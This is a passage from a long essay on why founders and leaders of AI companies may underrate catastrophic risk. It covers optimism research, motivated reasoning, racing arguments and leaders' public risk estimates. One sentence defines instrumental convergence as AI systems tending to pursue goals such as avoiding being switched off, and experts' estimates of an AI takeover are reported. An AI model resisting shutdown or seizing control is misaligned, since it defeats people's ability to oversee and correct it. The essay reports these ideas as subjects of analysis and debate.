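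Entrepreneurs were, however, more willing than managers and employees to risk losing money. Another test offered participants an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10. In the 2014 draft of their paper, Koudstaal and colleagues report that entrepreneurs gave losses 1.11 times the weight of gains on average, compared with 1.18 for managers and 1.23 for employees. An entrepreneur with the average weight would risk losing up to about €5.40 for the chance of winning €6, and a manager up to about €5.10.

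For the project that gains 10 or loses 90, these weights put the highest risk worth taking, p*, at 9.1% for entrepreneurs and 8.6% for managers. If the same weights applied to large losses, which nobody has shown, founders' lower loss aversion would add only half a percentage point to the risk they accept. The study also doesn't show whether people who mind losses less become founders or whether running a business gets founders used to losing. At most 12% of the people invited took part.

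In *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025) surveyed 2,404 entrepreneurs, managers and employees and found no difference in optimism or overconfidence between entrepreneurs and managers. Both groups were more optimistic than employees in general outlook and in how they explained past events, and both were more likely to overestimate their own abilities. So replacing a founder with a professional manager may not bring in a more realistic view.

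The gap between these decision-makers and employees was much smaller when they forecast the economy as a whole. The decision-makers seem to be optimistic mainly about themselves, like the owners who gave their own firms 8.1 and similar firms 5.9.

Founders who run large companies seem more optimistic than professional chief executives. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups in the S&P 1500. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high. They also exercised their stock options in ways that suggested they thought their company was undervalued. The forecasts are the better evidence because they can be checked against actual earnings, whereas optimistic language might be salesmanship, and a founder may hold on to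 options out of loyalty or a wish to keep control.

This finding is compatible with the Dutch ones. Few founders run a company in the S&P 1500, and those who do may have been unusually confident from the start or become so by succeeding. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all run companies they co-founded, so they are more like these chief executives than like the average small-business owner.

Professional managers can also be badly overconfident, especially about how much they know. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which the finance chiefs of leading American companies gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 33% of the time.

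A leader who is too sure of an estimate may see little reason to wait for better information. If a leader is certain that the project with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90 carries a 10% risk, the project breaks even on average and further research seems pointless. A second leader thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, which also averages 10%. If research revealed the true figure, this leader could go ahead at 2%, for an expected gain of 8, and stop at 18%. Since the two results are equally likely, the research is worth 4 on average.

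**Expecting to live longer.** Dell'Era and colleagues report that Puri and Robinson (2013) found entrepreneurs expected to live about two years longer than other people, after allowing for differences in smoking, race and education. Some of them may be right, since people in poor health are less likely to start a company. Either way, this optimism slightly favours caution, because someone who expects more years has more to lose. For a person with 40 years left who is offered a treatment that adds 20, expecting two more years lowers p* only from 33% to 32%.

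### How honest errors produce optimistic founders

Founders could be too optimistic even if people in general weren't, because only some people who consider starting a company go on to do so. Suppose 100 people are each considering a venture with a true 30% chance of success. None of them knows this, so each makes an honest estimate. Twenty people estimate 10%, twenty estimate 20%, and so on up to 50%. The estimates average 30%, so the group is right on average.

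Each person has a decent job and will leave it to start a company only if they put their chance of success at 40% or more. The 40 people with the highest estimates start companies. Their estimates average 45%, which implies 18 successes, but only about 12 of the companies succeed. The founders are too optimistic by 15 percentage points on average, even though nobody lied or engaged in wishful thinking. Their subtle mistake was not lowering their estimates. Anyone who knew how widely such estimates vary should have suspected that a high one was partly luck.

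Landier and Thesmar set out this argument in algebra and draw two predictions from it. First, people with better jobs should be more optimistic when they become founders, because it takes a higher estimate to persuade them to leave. If the 100 people demanded a 50% chance, only 20 would enter, and they would be too optimistic by 20 points. Second, better information should reduce the error. If the estimates ranged only from 20% to 40%, and people again demanded a 40% chance, the entrants would be too optimistic by 10 points.

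The French data fit both predictions. Landier and Thesmar scored each forecast as 1 if the owner expected growth that didn't come, −1 if growth came unexpectedly, and 0 if the forecast was right. People who had started a firm from scratch scored 0.18 higher than those who had taken one over, and those pursuing a new idea of their own scored 0.08 higher than those who weren't. Both groups had less past evidence to go on. Graduates of elite schools, who could command high salaries elsewhere, scored 0.12 higher than high-school dropouts. Owners with experience in the industry scored 0.05 lower than those without it. The differences are modest, and everything the researchers measured, including the industry, explained only about 7% of the variation in scores.

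This is another form of the winner's curse. In Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, Augustin Landier points out that it doesn't apply to people who inherit a business, because they didn't choose the business out of enthusiasm.

Success can make the problem worse. In the example, the 12 founders who succeeded had ventures no better than the 28 that failed, but they have good reason to feel that they judged well. They are also the ones who can raise money for a second company and who are asked for advice. In the French data, owners who had started a business before scored 0.08 higher than first-time owners. Landier and Thesmar suggest that these experienced owners credit their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck. Selective memory may also contribute. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) connects managers' lasting overconfidence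 with flattering memories of their past performance.

Founders of AI companies have many of the features that strengthen this kind of selection. They could have earned a great deal elsewhere, and because nobody has built superintelligence, they have no past attempts to learn from. They do know their field well, which was associated with smaller errors in France, but knowing how to build AI systems may not help much in judging whether a system smarter than people would be safe.

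### Leaders who fear their own technology

A third of the owners in Cooper's survey saw no chance that their business would fail. Leaders who publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more do not rule out a bad outcome in this way. If they are overconfident, it is probably not about AI in general.

More likely, leaders overrate their ability to manage the danger better than rivals would. This would fit the evidence that founders and managers are hopeful mainly about themselves, and that volunteers in the entry game expected to beat strong competitors. Someone who starts an AI company because other developers are careless may not notice that some of those developers started for the same reason.

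This kind of overconfidence can make leaders who fear a technology more willing to build it. Suppose a leader believes that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it first, but only 10% if the leader's own company does. If the rival is certain to go ahead, winning the race appears to cut the risk by 10 percentage points. A more frightened leader who put the two risks at 40% and 20% would see twice as much benefit in winning. If the leader's company is in fact no safer than the rival, winning doesn't reduce the risk, and racing may leave both companies less time for safety work.

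All this is an inference from research on other people, and there are reasons to doubt it. Making superintelligence safe is extremely hard, and Moore and Cain's results suggest that people tend to underrate themselves relative to others on hard tasks. One company may also be more careful than another, which would at least partly justify its leader's confidence.

Researchers could test the idea by asking each leader in confidence to estimate the chance that their own company's AI will cause a catastrophe, and the chance that a typical rival's will. Confidentiality would matter because a chief executive can hardly tell the public that a competitor is safer. If the leaders of three companies each said that theirs was the safest, at least two would be wrong, though the answers wouldn't reveal which.

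Forecasts of more ordinary events would be more useful because researchers could check them. Leaders could predict how their own and their rivals' next models will perform on the same independent safety tests, or how many serious incidents each company will have in a year. Leaders who repeatedly overestimated their own company but not its rivals would be showing this bias. Because there are so few leaders, researchers would need many forecasts from each one to distinguish bias from bad luck.

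### When optimism is worth having

Founders' optimism can be good for everyone else. Suppose an idea costs its founder 1 to try and has a 10% chance of producing something worth 30 to society, of which the founder would keep 5. A realistic founder expects to get back 0.5 and doesn't try. An optimist who thinks the chance is 30% expects 1.5 and goes ahead. If ten optimists try ideas like this, they spend 10 in total, and on average one succeeds, producing 30 for society, of which the founders get 5, half of what they spent.

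Real founders often do badly too. Landier and Thesmar cite a finding that after ten years in business, the median entrepreneur earns 35% less than they could have expected in a job. The benefit to society is also limited in the model by Dell'Era and colleagues, because optimists of modest ability crowd out more talented people who judge their own chances correctly.

A founder can also have good reason to try an idea with poor odds without being optimistic, because they can close the company and get a job if it doesn't work. Several of the economic models that Dell'Era and colleagues review rely on this option to quit. The founder spends some time and money to learn whether the idea is good.

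That argument doesn't hold when a failure can't be undone. Ten failed restaurants don't reduce the value of an eleventh that succeeds, but a catastrophe that kills everyone also destroys the benefits of every earlier success. If a company accepted a 2% chance of extinction at each of 20 releases, its total chance of causing extinction would be about one in three.

Investors in ordinary companies can partly protect themselves against a founder's optimism. An optimistic founder who is sure of a plan may dismiss early bad results. Landier and Thesmar argue that short-term loans help because the lender can take control if the company misses an early payment and force a change of plan. Optimists readily accept these terms because they expect never to miss a payment. In the French data, owners who had expected too much used somewhat more short-term credit.

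An AI company could make a similar commitment by giving outsiders the power to halt development if a safety test went badly. This would work only if the test revealed the danger before it caused a disaster. A leader who is confident that the company's systems will pass should expect to lose little by making this promise. One who refuses may be less confident than they sound, or may expect rivals to continue without making the same promise.

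## How people come to believe what suits them

Honest errors can make founders too optimistic as a group, because the people with the highest estimates are the ones who go ahead. But wanting good news may also raise a founder's estimate. Psychologists have studied for decades how people convince themselves of things without noticing.

### How a wish turns into a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and believe it only if they can find enough support. Their wish biases the search for that support. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may come up with a theory about why their personality suits academic work. The memories may all be accurate, but the person doesn't realize that a different wish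 would have brought different ones to mind.

People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. In a 1987 study by Kunda, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference, and among women it mattered only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men and women presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine, so the personal threat is the most likely explanation.

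In a later caffeine experiment, readers who had reason to dislike a study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods less sound, but they could still tell the study's strong parts from its weak ones. A leader who reasons like this would give a good warning some weight, but too little. Suppose two equally good reports put the risk of disaster at 20% and 4%. A fair reader averages them and gets 12%. A reader who gives the alarming report only a quarter of the total weight gets 8%. If both would accept a risk of up to 10%, only the biased reader would go ahead.

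People may also stop looking once they have an answer they like, an idea Kunda credits to Arie Kruglanski and colleagues. Suppose a safety test misses a real danger 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, a team that runs the test up to three times and stops at the first clean result will miss the danger about 66% of the time, even without falsifying anything.

Kunda suggests that people's wishes may influence their beliefs only by affecting which question they ask themselves. In one experiment, people who considered whether they were extraverted recalled more of their own outgoing behaviour, and judged themselves more outgoing, than people who considered whether they were introverted. Similarly, a leader who asks "Can we make this safe?" may collect different evidence from one who asks "Could this kill everyone?"

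The main objection to this research is that people may be defending what they expect rather than what they want. In a well-known experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with whichever study contradicted them. But each side may sincerely have thought that study less plausible. Kunda accepted that many experiments have this weakness, but argued that motives better explain the evidence as a whole. For instance, people who freely argue for a view they don't hold often shift towards it afterwards, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. People who had taken a tranquillizer didn't shift, which is hard to explain if feelings play no part.

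Telling people to be objective did not make them fairer to the study of capital punishment whose findings they disliked. The bias disappeared when researchers asked them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Other experiments found that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to someone, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. This gives some support for requiring AI companies to state, before they run a safety test, how they will interpret the results. However, most participants in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer, whereas a company that has spent billions on a model has a very strong reason to want it to pass.

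### Taking sides

Researchers randomly assigned participants to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a legal dispute over a road accident and gave them extensive material to read. The assigned role shifted what participants considered a fair settlement in the direction that suited them. Because chance decided what each person wanted to be true, differences in their earlier beliefs can't explain the shift.

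In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed these experiments and concluded that the bias causes negotiations to fail. Suppose a trial would cost each side $5,000, and both expect the judge to award $50,000. The plaintiff should accept anything above $45,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to $55,000, so they can settle anywhere in between. But if the plaintiff expects $58,000 and the defendant expects $42,000, the plaintiff won't take less than $53,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $47,000. Each thinks the other is being unreasonable, and they go to court, where they spend $10,000 between them that a settlement would have saved.

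Babcock and Loewenstein traced the bias to selective evaluation of information, and found that correcting it made agreement more likely. They also found biased views of fairness among real negotiators, the members of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. In the bargaining experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), the size of the two sides' biases strongly predicted how long costly strikes lasted.

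These participants had held their roles only briefly, while the founder of an AI company is on one side for years and has shares, colleagues and a reputation that depend on it. But self-interest may distort judgments of fairness more easily than estimates of physical danger, because fairness is partly a matter of opinion. Leaders who disagree about how to share the burden of slowing down are in much the same position as the bargainers, and each could sincerely regard a self-serving deal as fair.

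### Wishful thinking under threat of a shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on whether fear distorts people's judgment even of something right in front of them. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one in three chance of a mild electric shock, and in others a right tilt did. People's answers had no effect on the shock, so the best strategy was to be accurate.

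Participants identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns correctly, but only 68.6% of those that could bring a shock. The gap was largest for the hardest patterns, at about 8 percentage points. Three online experiments with 1,054 people replaced the shock with a loss of money, and people again made more mistakes on the threatening patterns. Across all four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of people's advantage over guessing.

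The researchers had expected larger rewards for accuracy to help. In their model, people balance the comfort of a false belief against its cost, and the amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ/(M + 2λ).

Z is how bad the shock is, q is its probability after a threatening pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from dreading it. M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the mental difficulty of distorting a belief, which is greater when the evidence is clear. W should decrease with M and increase with Z.

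In the first three experiments, raising the reward made no clear difference, even from £0.05 to £10. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but increased wishful thinking by only about 3 points, which could be chance. People don't seem to weigh the benefits of deceiving themselves against the risks.

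In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could get clearer evidence by counting. Here a higher reward did reduce wishful thinking, but only among people who counted at least some of the time. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time, which left little room for wishful thinking.

This suggests that paying AI developers to be accurate would work better for some questions than others. Whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus is a little like the dots, because more testing gives a better answer. Predicting whether a future superintelligence would turn against people is more like the striped pattern, since a leader could think about it for months, with a strong incentive to get it right, and still believe the least frightening answer.

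In a fifth experiment, with 600 participants, Engelmann and colleagues described the same payments either as losses from a starting sum or as gains. People were wishful about losses by about 14 points. They were slightly pessimistic about gains, though some may have been hedging, since betting against a gain meant they might at least collect the accuracy bonus. If the result carries over to technology leaders, the hope of a fortune may distort their judgment less than the fear of losing one. Fear of extinction could also lower a leader's estimate of the risk, because the thought is so unpleasant. But participants in these experiments could do nothing to prevent the shock or the loss, and a leader who can act on a threat has more reason to assess it realistically.

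### Bankers who shared the losses

The standard remedy for moral hazard is to make leaders share the losses they cause. This can make them more careful about a known risk, but it doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken belief about how large the risk is. The best evidence comes from the American housing crash.

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Much of the lending depended on securitization, in which banks bundle mortgages and sell investors a share of the repayments. After the crash, many people assumed the sellers had known the bundles were bad. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked what such sellers did with their own homes.

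"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" uses public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers picked from the attendance list of a 2006 securitization conference. It compares them with 400 lawyers outside real estate and 400 analysts who studied companies other than homebuilders. Anyone who expected a crash should have sold a home during the boom, or at least not bought another. A manager's own home is a good test of what the manager believed because the manager's bonus doesn't depend on it.

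The managers did the opposite. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with seven among the analysts and eight among the lawyers. After adjusting for age and existing second homes, the gap with the analysts is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap with the lawyers could be. The managers were no quicker to sell before the crash, and their property investments did worse overall than those of either group. The difference from the analysts was larger in southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

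Managers who foresaw the crash should also have expected their bonuses to stop, but Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought homes more cautiously for their income. This makes it less likely that they expected a crash and bought anyway because their bonuses were so large. It is harder to rule out that some managers protected themselves in ways that property records don't reveal, such as betting against housing shares. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers, so their purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans. Their mistake may not have come from motivated thinking either, because it may have been impossible to see the crash coming from the information they had.

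Bank chief executives had even more at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 American banks and found that in 2006 the typical chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Having more to lose did not appear to improve their judgment. Banks whose chiefs had the largest stakes did no better in the crisis than other banks, and there was some evidence that they did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. The chiefs didn't sell before the crash, and they lost large sums.

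Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that bank chief executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders and did not expect the losses that followed. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe a rival hypothesis, in which pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. The executives' own large losses in 2008 don't rule this out. An executive might take $200 million out of a bank in bonuses and share sales during a boom, then lose another $150 million in shares when it collapses. If a cautious strategy would have earned $100 million in total, the reckless one still earned more. A big shareholding also gives a chief executive the same interests as other shareholders, who can gain from risks that fall partly on lenders and taxpayers.

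The home purchases are therefore stronger evidence of mistaken belief than the chiefs' shareholdings, although less senior people made them. They are also compatible with the finding that New England bankers took fewer risks when they had more to lose. Suppose a larger stake lowers the highest risk a banker will accept, p*, from 30% to 10%. A banker who believes the risk is 15% will now stop, but one who believes it is 1% will carry on.

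Some leaders stake their own lives on their technology. Stockton Rush, the chief executive and co-founder of OceanGate, died with four other people in June 2023 when the company's submersible *Titan* imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Rush had dismissed warnings from an employee and from outside experts. In a 2025 report, the US Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable. It criticized the vessel's design and inspection, and a workplace where managers used the threat of dismissal to discourage people from raising safety concerns. The company had kept using the hull after its sensors recorded signs of damage in 2022.

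Rush was on board, which is good evidence that he thought the dive was worth the risk. He may have believed the vessel was safe, or been willing to accept more danger than his passengers would have if they had known what he knew. His case shows that the prospect of dying isn't always enough to make a leader take a warning seriously. One disaster is too little evidence to judge how often founders make this mistake, because inventors who heeded a warning and survived rarely make the news.

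### How denial can spread

Leaders rarely form their beliefs alone. Cheng and colleagues mention contagious wishful thinking as one way over-optimism could have spread through finance. The economist Roland Bénabou turned this idea into a model of groupthink in 2013. In the model, people dread a bad future before it arrives and suffer from it when it does. They can avoid the dread by ignoring bad news, but then they continue a failing project and make their eventual losses worse.

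Whether ignoring bad news is worthwhile depends on what colleagues do. For example, two partners learn that their project is failing. Each partner's basic loss is 2 if the other faces the truth and stops, and 10 if the other carries on. Facing the truth adds dread equal to half the expected loss, while ignoring it avoids the dread but adds 3 to the loss.

| | The other partner faces the truth | The other partner ignores it |
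|---|---|---|
| Total cost of facing the truth | 2 + 1 = 3 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Total cost of ignoring it | 2 + 3 = 5 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

It is better to be realistic when one's partner is, but a partner in denial makes the truth so bleak that denial becomes less painful. Both partners can therefore end up facing the truth and losing 3 each, or ignoring it and losing 13 each, with the same personalities and information in both cases. Denial spreads only when it makes other people's future worse. If one partner's stubborn optimism protected the other from losses, the truth would be easier to face.

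AI companies fit the harmful case, because a rival that ignores the danger makes the future worse for everyone. The model predicts that each company's recklessness makes it harder for people at the others to admit how bad things are. It also predicts that if a binding agreement stopped the rivals, the truth would be less frightening and leaders might become more honest with themselves. This is a theory, though, and several AI leaders openly say their technology could kill everyone, which isn't how people in complete denial behave. They could still be in denial about something narrower, such as whether their own safety plan will work.

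A board of directors ought to interrupt this process, but a chief executive can influence what the board pays attention to. Christopher Tuggle and colleagues examined transcripts from 88 public companies with 197 chief executives over 20 years, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society. Boards tended to discuss risk-taking more positively under more narcissistic chief executives, and companies tended to spend more on risky strategies when those discussions were more positive. A chief executive who also chairs the board can choose who speaks and which outside experts attend. Over time, a chief executive can also help choose directors who are likely to agree with them.

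The researchers couldn't give the chief executives a personality test, so they measured narcissism by how much more the chiefs earned than other executives, how prominently their photographs appeared in company reports and how often the reports named them. A powerful chief might score high on all of these without being a narcissist, so the influence on the board may come from power rather than personality. That would be just as worrying in a company run by a dominant founder.

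### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

Most self-serving beliefs about a danger make it look smaller. But a leader can admit the full danger of superintelligence and still justify building it by arguing that someone will build it regardless, so it had better be someone careful.

Elon Musk gave a weaker version of this argument in June 2025. Musk, who had long warned about AI, said that it was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. The quotation appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Musk's remark explains why staying out might achieve nothing, but it doesn't show that joining would help. For that, he would also need to be more careful than the people he might beat.

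A little algebra brings out what the full argument requires. Suppose that if a company stays out, others build superintelligence with probability q, and their system causes a catastrophe with probability R. If the company joins, somebody certainly builds it. The company gets there first with probability w, and its system then carries a risk S. Otherwise a rival wins, with a risk R′ that may differ from R because the race is now faster. Joining makes the world safer if

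wS + (1 − w)R′ < qR.

Suppose a company has an even chance of winning the race to build a technology, and the risk is 10% if it wins and 20% if a rival does. If others are certain to build the technology and the race doesn't make anyone less careful, joining lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. On these premises, a leader who cared only about humanity would join.

Modest changes to the assumptions would reverse the result. If there were a 30% chance that nobody else would build it, staying out would carry a risk of only 14%. If the extra competition instead raised every company's risk by two-fifths, to 14% for the company and 28% for the rival, joining would raise the overall risk to 21%. A company with little chance of winning has a weaker case for joining. If its chance is one in ten, joining lowers the risk by just one percentage point, and that benefit disappears if the race raises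 the rival's risk from 20% to a little over 21%.

The argument also assumes that the company has no better way to help. Its founders might do more good by studying safety without racing, or by campaigning for rules that lower q. A leader can reply that governments listen to companies at the frontier, and that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Both points may be true, but they are further premises that need evidence.

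Nearly every competitor can use this argument at the same time, and most of them may be telling the truth. Imagine five companies whose systems would carry risks of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18%. All but the last can honestly say that a less careful company is competing. If all five compete and are equally likely to win, the average risk is 14%, before counting any harm from hurrying. If the other four left the work to the most careful company, the risk would be 10%. Companies that use this argument compare themselves with their worst rival, when they should ask who would win if they stayed out.

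The prediction that someone will build the technology can also be self-fulfilling. Five companies might each be willing to stop if the others did, but if each expects the others to continue, all five will continue. Each leader's prediction then comes true because the others made the same prediction. An agreement among the five could change all their predictions at once, which no leader can do by reasoning alone.

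This is the sort of justification one would expect from Kunda's work. It would persuade many neutral observers, and it depends on facts that nobody can check, such as what a rival would have done. It also becomes more persuasive as the danger grows, so a leader who relies on it may never see evidence strong enough to make them stop. The argument could still be correct despite being convenient, since countries have faced real rivals in arms races.

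### Separating sincere from convenient use

A leader's tone of voice reveals very little, because sincere people and people who have fooled themselves sound alike. Behaviour can be more informative when the two groups would act differently. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a leader uses an argument sincerely or for convenience. If 80% of sincere leaders would accept a limit that hurts their interests, but only 20% of the others would, then a leader's acceptance raises the chance of sincerity from 50% to 80%. If 90% of both groups would sign a statement of concern, a signature leaves that chance at 50%.

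**Limits set in advance.** Leaders who are racing only to keep a worse company from winning should be able to say what would end the need to race, and what danger in their own company's systems would make them stop. They have to set these limits before the evidence arrives, or they will judge it knowing which answer would set the company back. A company that loosens its limits each time it gets close to them is acting as though it accepts the argument for racing because it is convenient, although better knowledge can sometimes justify a change. Outsiders can more easily tell which is happening if the company has said beforehand what sort of evidence would count.

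**Sacrifices.** If a company sincerely believes that safety is the reason for it to be at the frontier, it should also be willing to give things up. It should share safety discoveries with rivals, because a safer rival reduces the risk whoever wins. It should also be willing to delay a profitable product when the delay wouldn't help a less careful competitor. An employee who resigns gives up a salary, but this shows only that the person who left was sincere. Even large sacrifices can mislead, since a reputation for caution attracts talented staff and customers.

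A leader who builds a risky technology only because others will build it anyway should support a binding rule that stops everyone, including the leader's own company. *If Anyone Builds It* applies this test to the claim that China will build superintelligence if American companies don't. It argues that someone who thought it terrible for either country to build it would at least raise the idea of a treaty. It adds that people at AI companies did not give China as their reason when OpenAI began in 2015. A reason given only after the decision deserves suspicion, but it may still be a good one, since the competition has changed a great deal since then.

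Support for rules in general is weak evidence of sincerity. A leading company may favour costly safety requirements because smaller rivals can't afford them. A more demanding test is whether the company supports a rule that would make it lose its lead, and whether its lobbyists say the same thing in private as its chief executive says in public. Opposing a particular bill proves little, because a sincere leader could think it badly written or expect foreign companies to ignore it.

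### Suspecting everyone equally

Critics of AI companies have motives too. A safety researcher's job, funding and standing depend partly on others believing that AI is dangerous. An author whose book predicts extinction would be embarrassed to become less worried. Companies that are behind gain if regulators slow the leaders, and companies that give their models away gain if the public thinks the risks are exaggerated. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan notes that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, and warns that people may notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

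The accusation of motivated thinking is too easy to make against any opponent to help anyone estimate the risk. People can say that developers play down the danger to protect their profits, or that researchers exaggerate it to protect their grants. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and suggests that many AI leaders don't feel the fear that their words imply, but it acknowledges that this is a guess.

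Researchers could learn more by asking the same people for their estimates before and after they join an AI company, receive shares or move to a safety organization. If the estimates changed when people's stakes did, that would suggest motivated reasoning, though people also learn things in a new job. Researchers could also include questions whose answers soon become known, to see whose errors tend to favor their financial interests.

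Experts may also disagree because they know different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas like this. They may have been unworried because they hadn't encountered the arguments, not because they had a stake in dismissing them.

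Field asked safety researchers, academics and people in industry whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. We would expect this order if motivated reasoning shaped the answers. But industry respondents were also the most likely to reject the claim that safety work wastes time, which a profit motive alone doesn't easily explain. The sample, with only about 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry, is too small to support firm conclusions from either result. Only a tenth of those Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

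Knowledge and motive are also hard to separate, because people choose what to read. Someone who worries about AI will learn the vocabulary of AI safety, while someone who finds the subject silly or threatening may avoid it. Ignorance is a poor explanation for what the heads of frontier AI companies believe about AI risk, because several of them were discussing AI safety arguments before they started their companies.

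## What AI company leaders have said, what they stand to gain, and what they have done

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects these remarks and others by many other technology leaders.

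Someone who believes this and builds AI anyway could be acting from self-interest, biased thinking, pressure from rivals, or a sincere belief that taking part makes the world safer. Outsiders can't observe a leader's motives directly, but leaders' words, holdings and decisions are partly public, and some of them fit one explanation better than another.

### The odds they give

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been the most willing to give numbers. In July 2023 he put the risk that AI would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). On September 17, 2025, he told a conference in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of a June 2026 interview, puts his estimate of the chance that civilization collapses at 10% to 25%.

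Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2025 that the future was "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome". In a video clip on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* page, he compared the remaining 10% or so to *Terminator*.

These numbers describe different events. Things could go "really, really badly" through a war or a dictatorship that most people survive, and civilization could collapse without humanity dying out. But the numbers are high on any reading. The highest risk worth taking is p* = g/(g + l), so someone who knowingly goes ahead at a 25% risk must consider the gain from success (g) at least a third as large as the loss from failure (l). At a 10% risk, the gain must be at least a ninth as large. A leader who thinks taking part lowers the risk can avoid this conclusion.

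Amodei's estimates of the danger from AI have hardly changed since 2023, while Anthropic's value has risen from a few billion dollars to hundreds of times that. If his growing stake were leading him to see less danger, his estimates should have fallen. This is modest evidence against motivated reasoning about AI in general, but an unbiased estimate might have risen over those years. The evidence also has no bearing on whether he overrates his own company.

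Altman's tone has changed more. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed dangers such as disinformation and cyberattacks but not extinction, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. That November he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and the only drawback he named in a long 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. Obsolete notes that he became more cheerful as OpenAI came closer to profit. Motivated reasoning could explain this change, but so could tact, since he has investors and regulators to reassure. He may also have changed his mind for good reasons.

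By 2026 Altman sounded grave again. In July he declined to estimate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, TMZ reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he said even a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable, but that he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

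He has a point about the estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. But a limit on those odds doesn't restrain anyone if nobody will estimate them.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), joined the company's board and safety committee in September 2026. Two months later he estimated about a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. He thought building AI as fast as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip", according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

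Christiano's 20% covers more than extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Altman's 10%. Still, unless Altman thinks his director is badly wrong or believes that OpenAI is reducing a danger others would create anyway, the company is carrying on despite a risk close to the one he calls unacceptable. In October Altman said the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. That needn't contradict his position, since many harms are far less severe than extinction.

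Google's leaders have been vaguer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that nobody knows what happens next, and he proposed an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown (The Decoder). Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's first chief operating officer, said in August that the odds of extinction are "not zero" (Fortune, 2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in 2025 but was optimistic that people would avoid the worst.

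### What they say about their own motives

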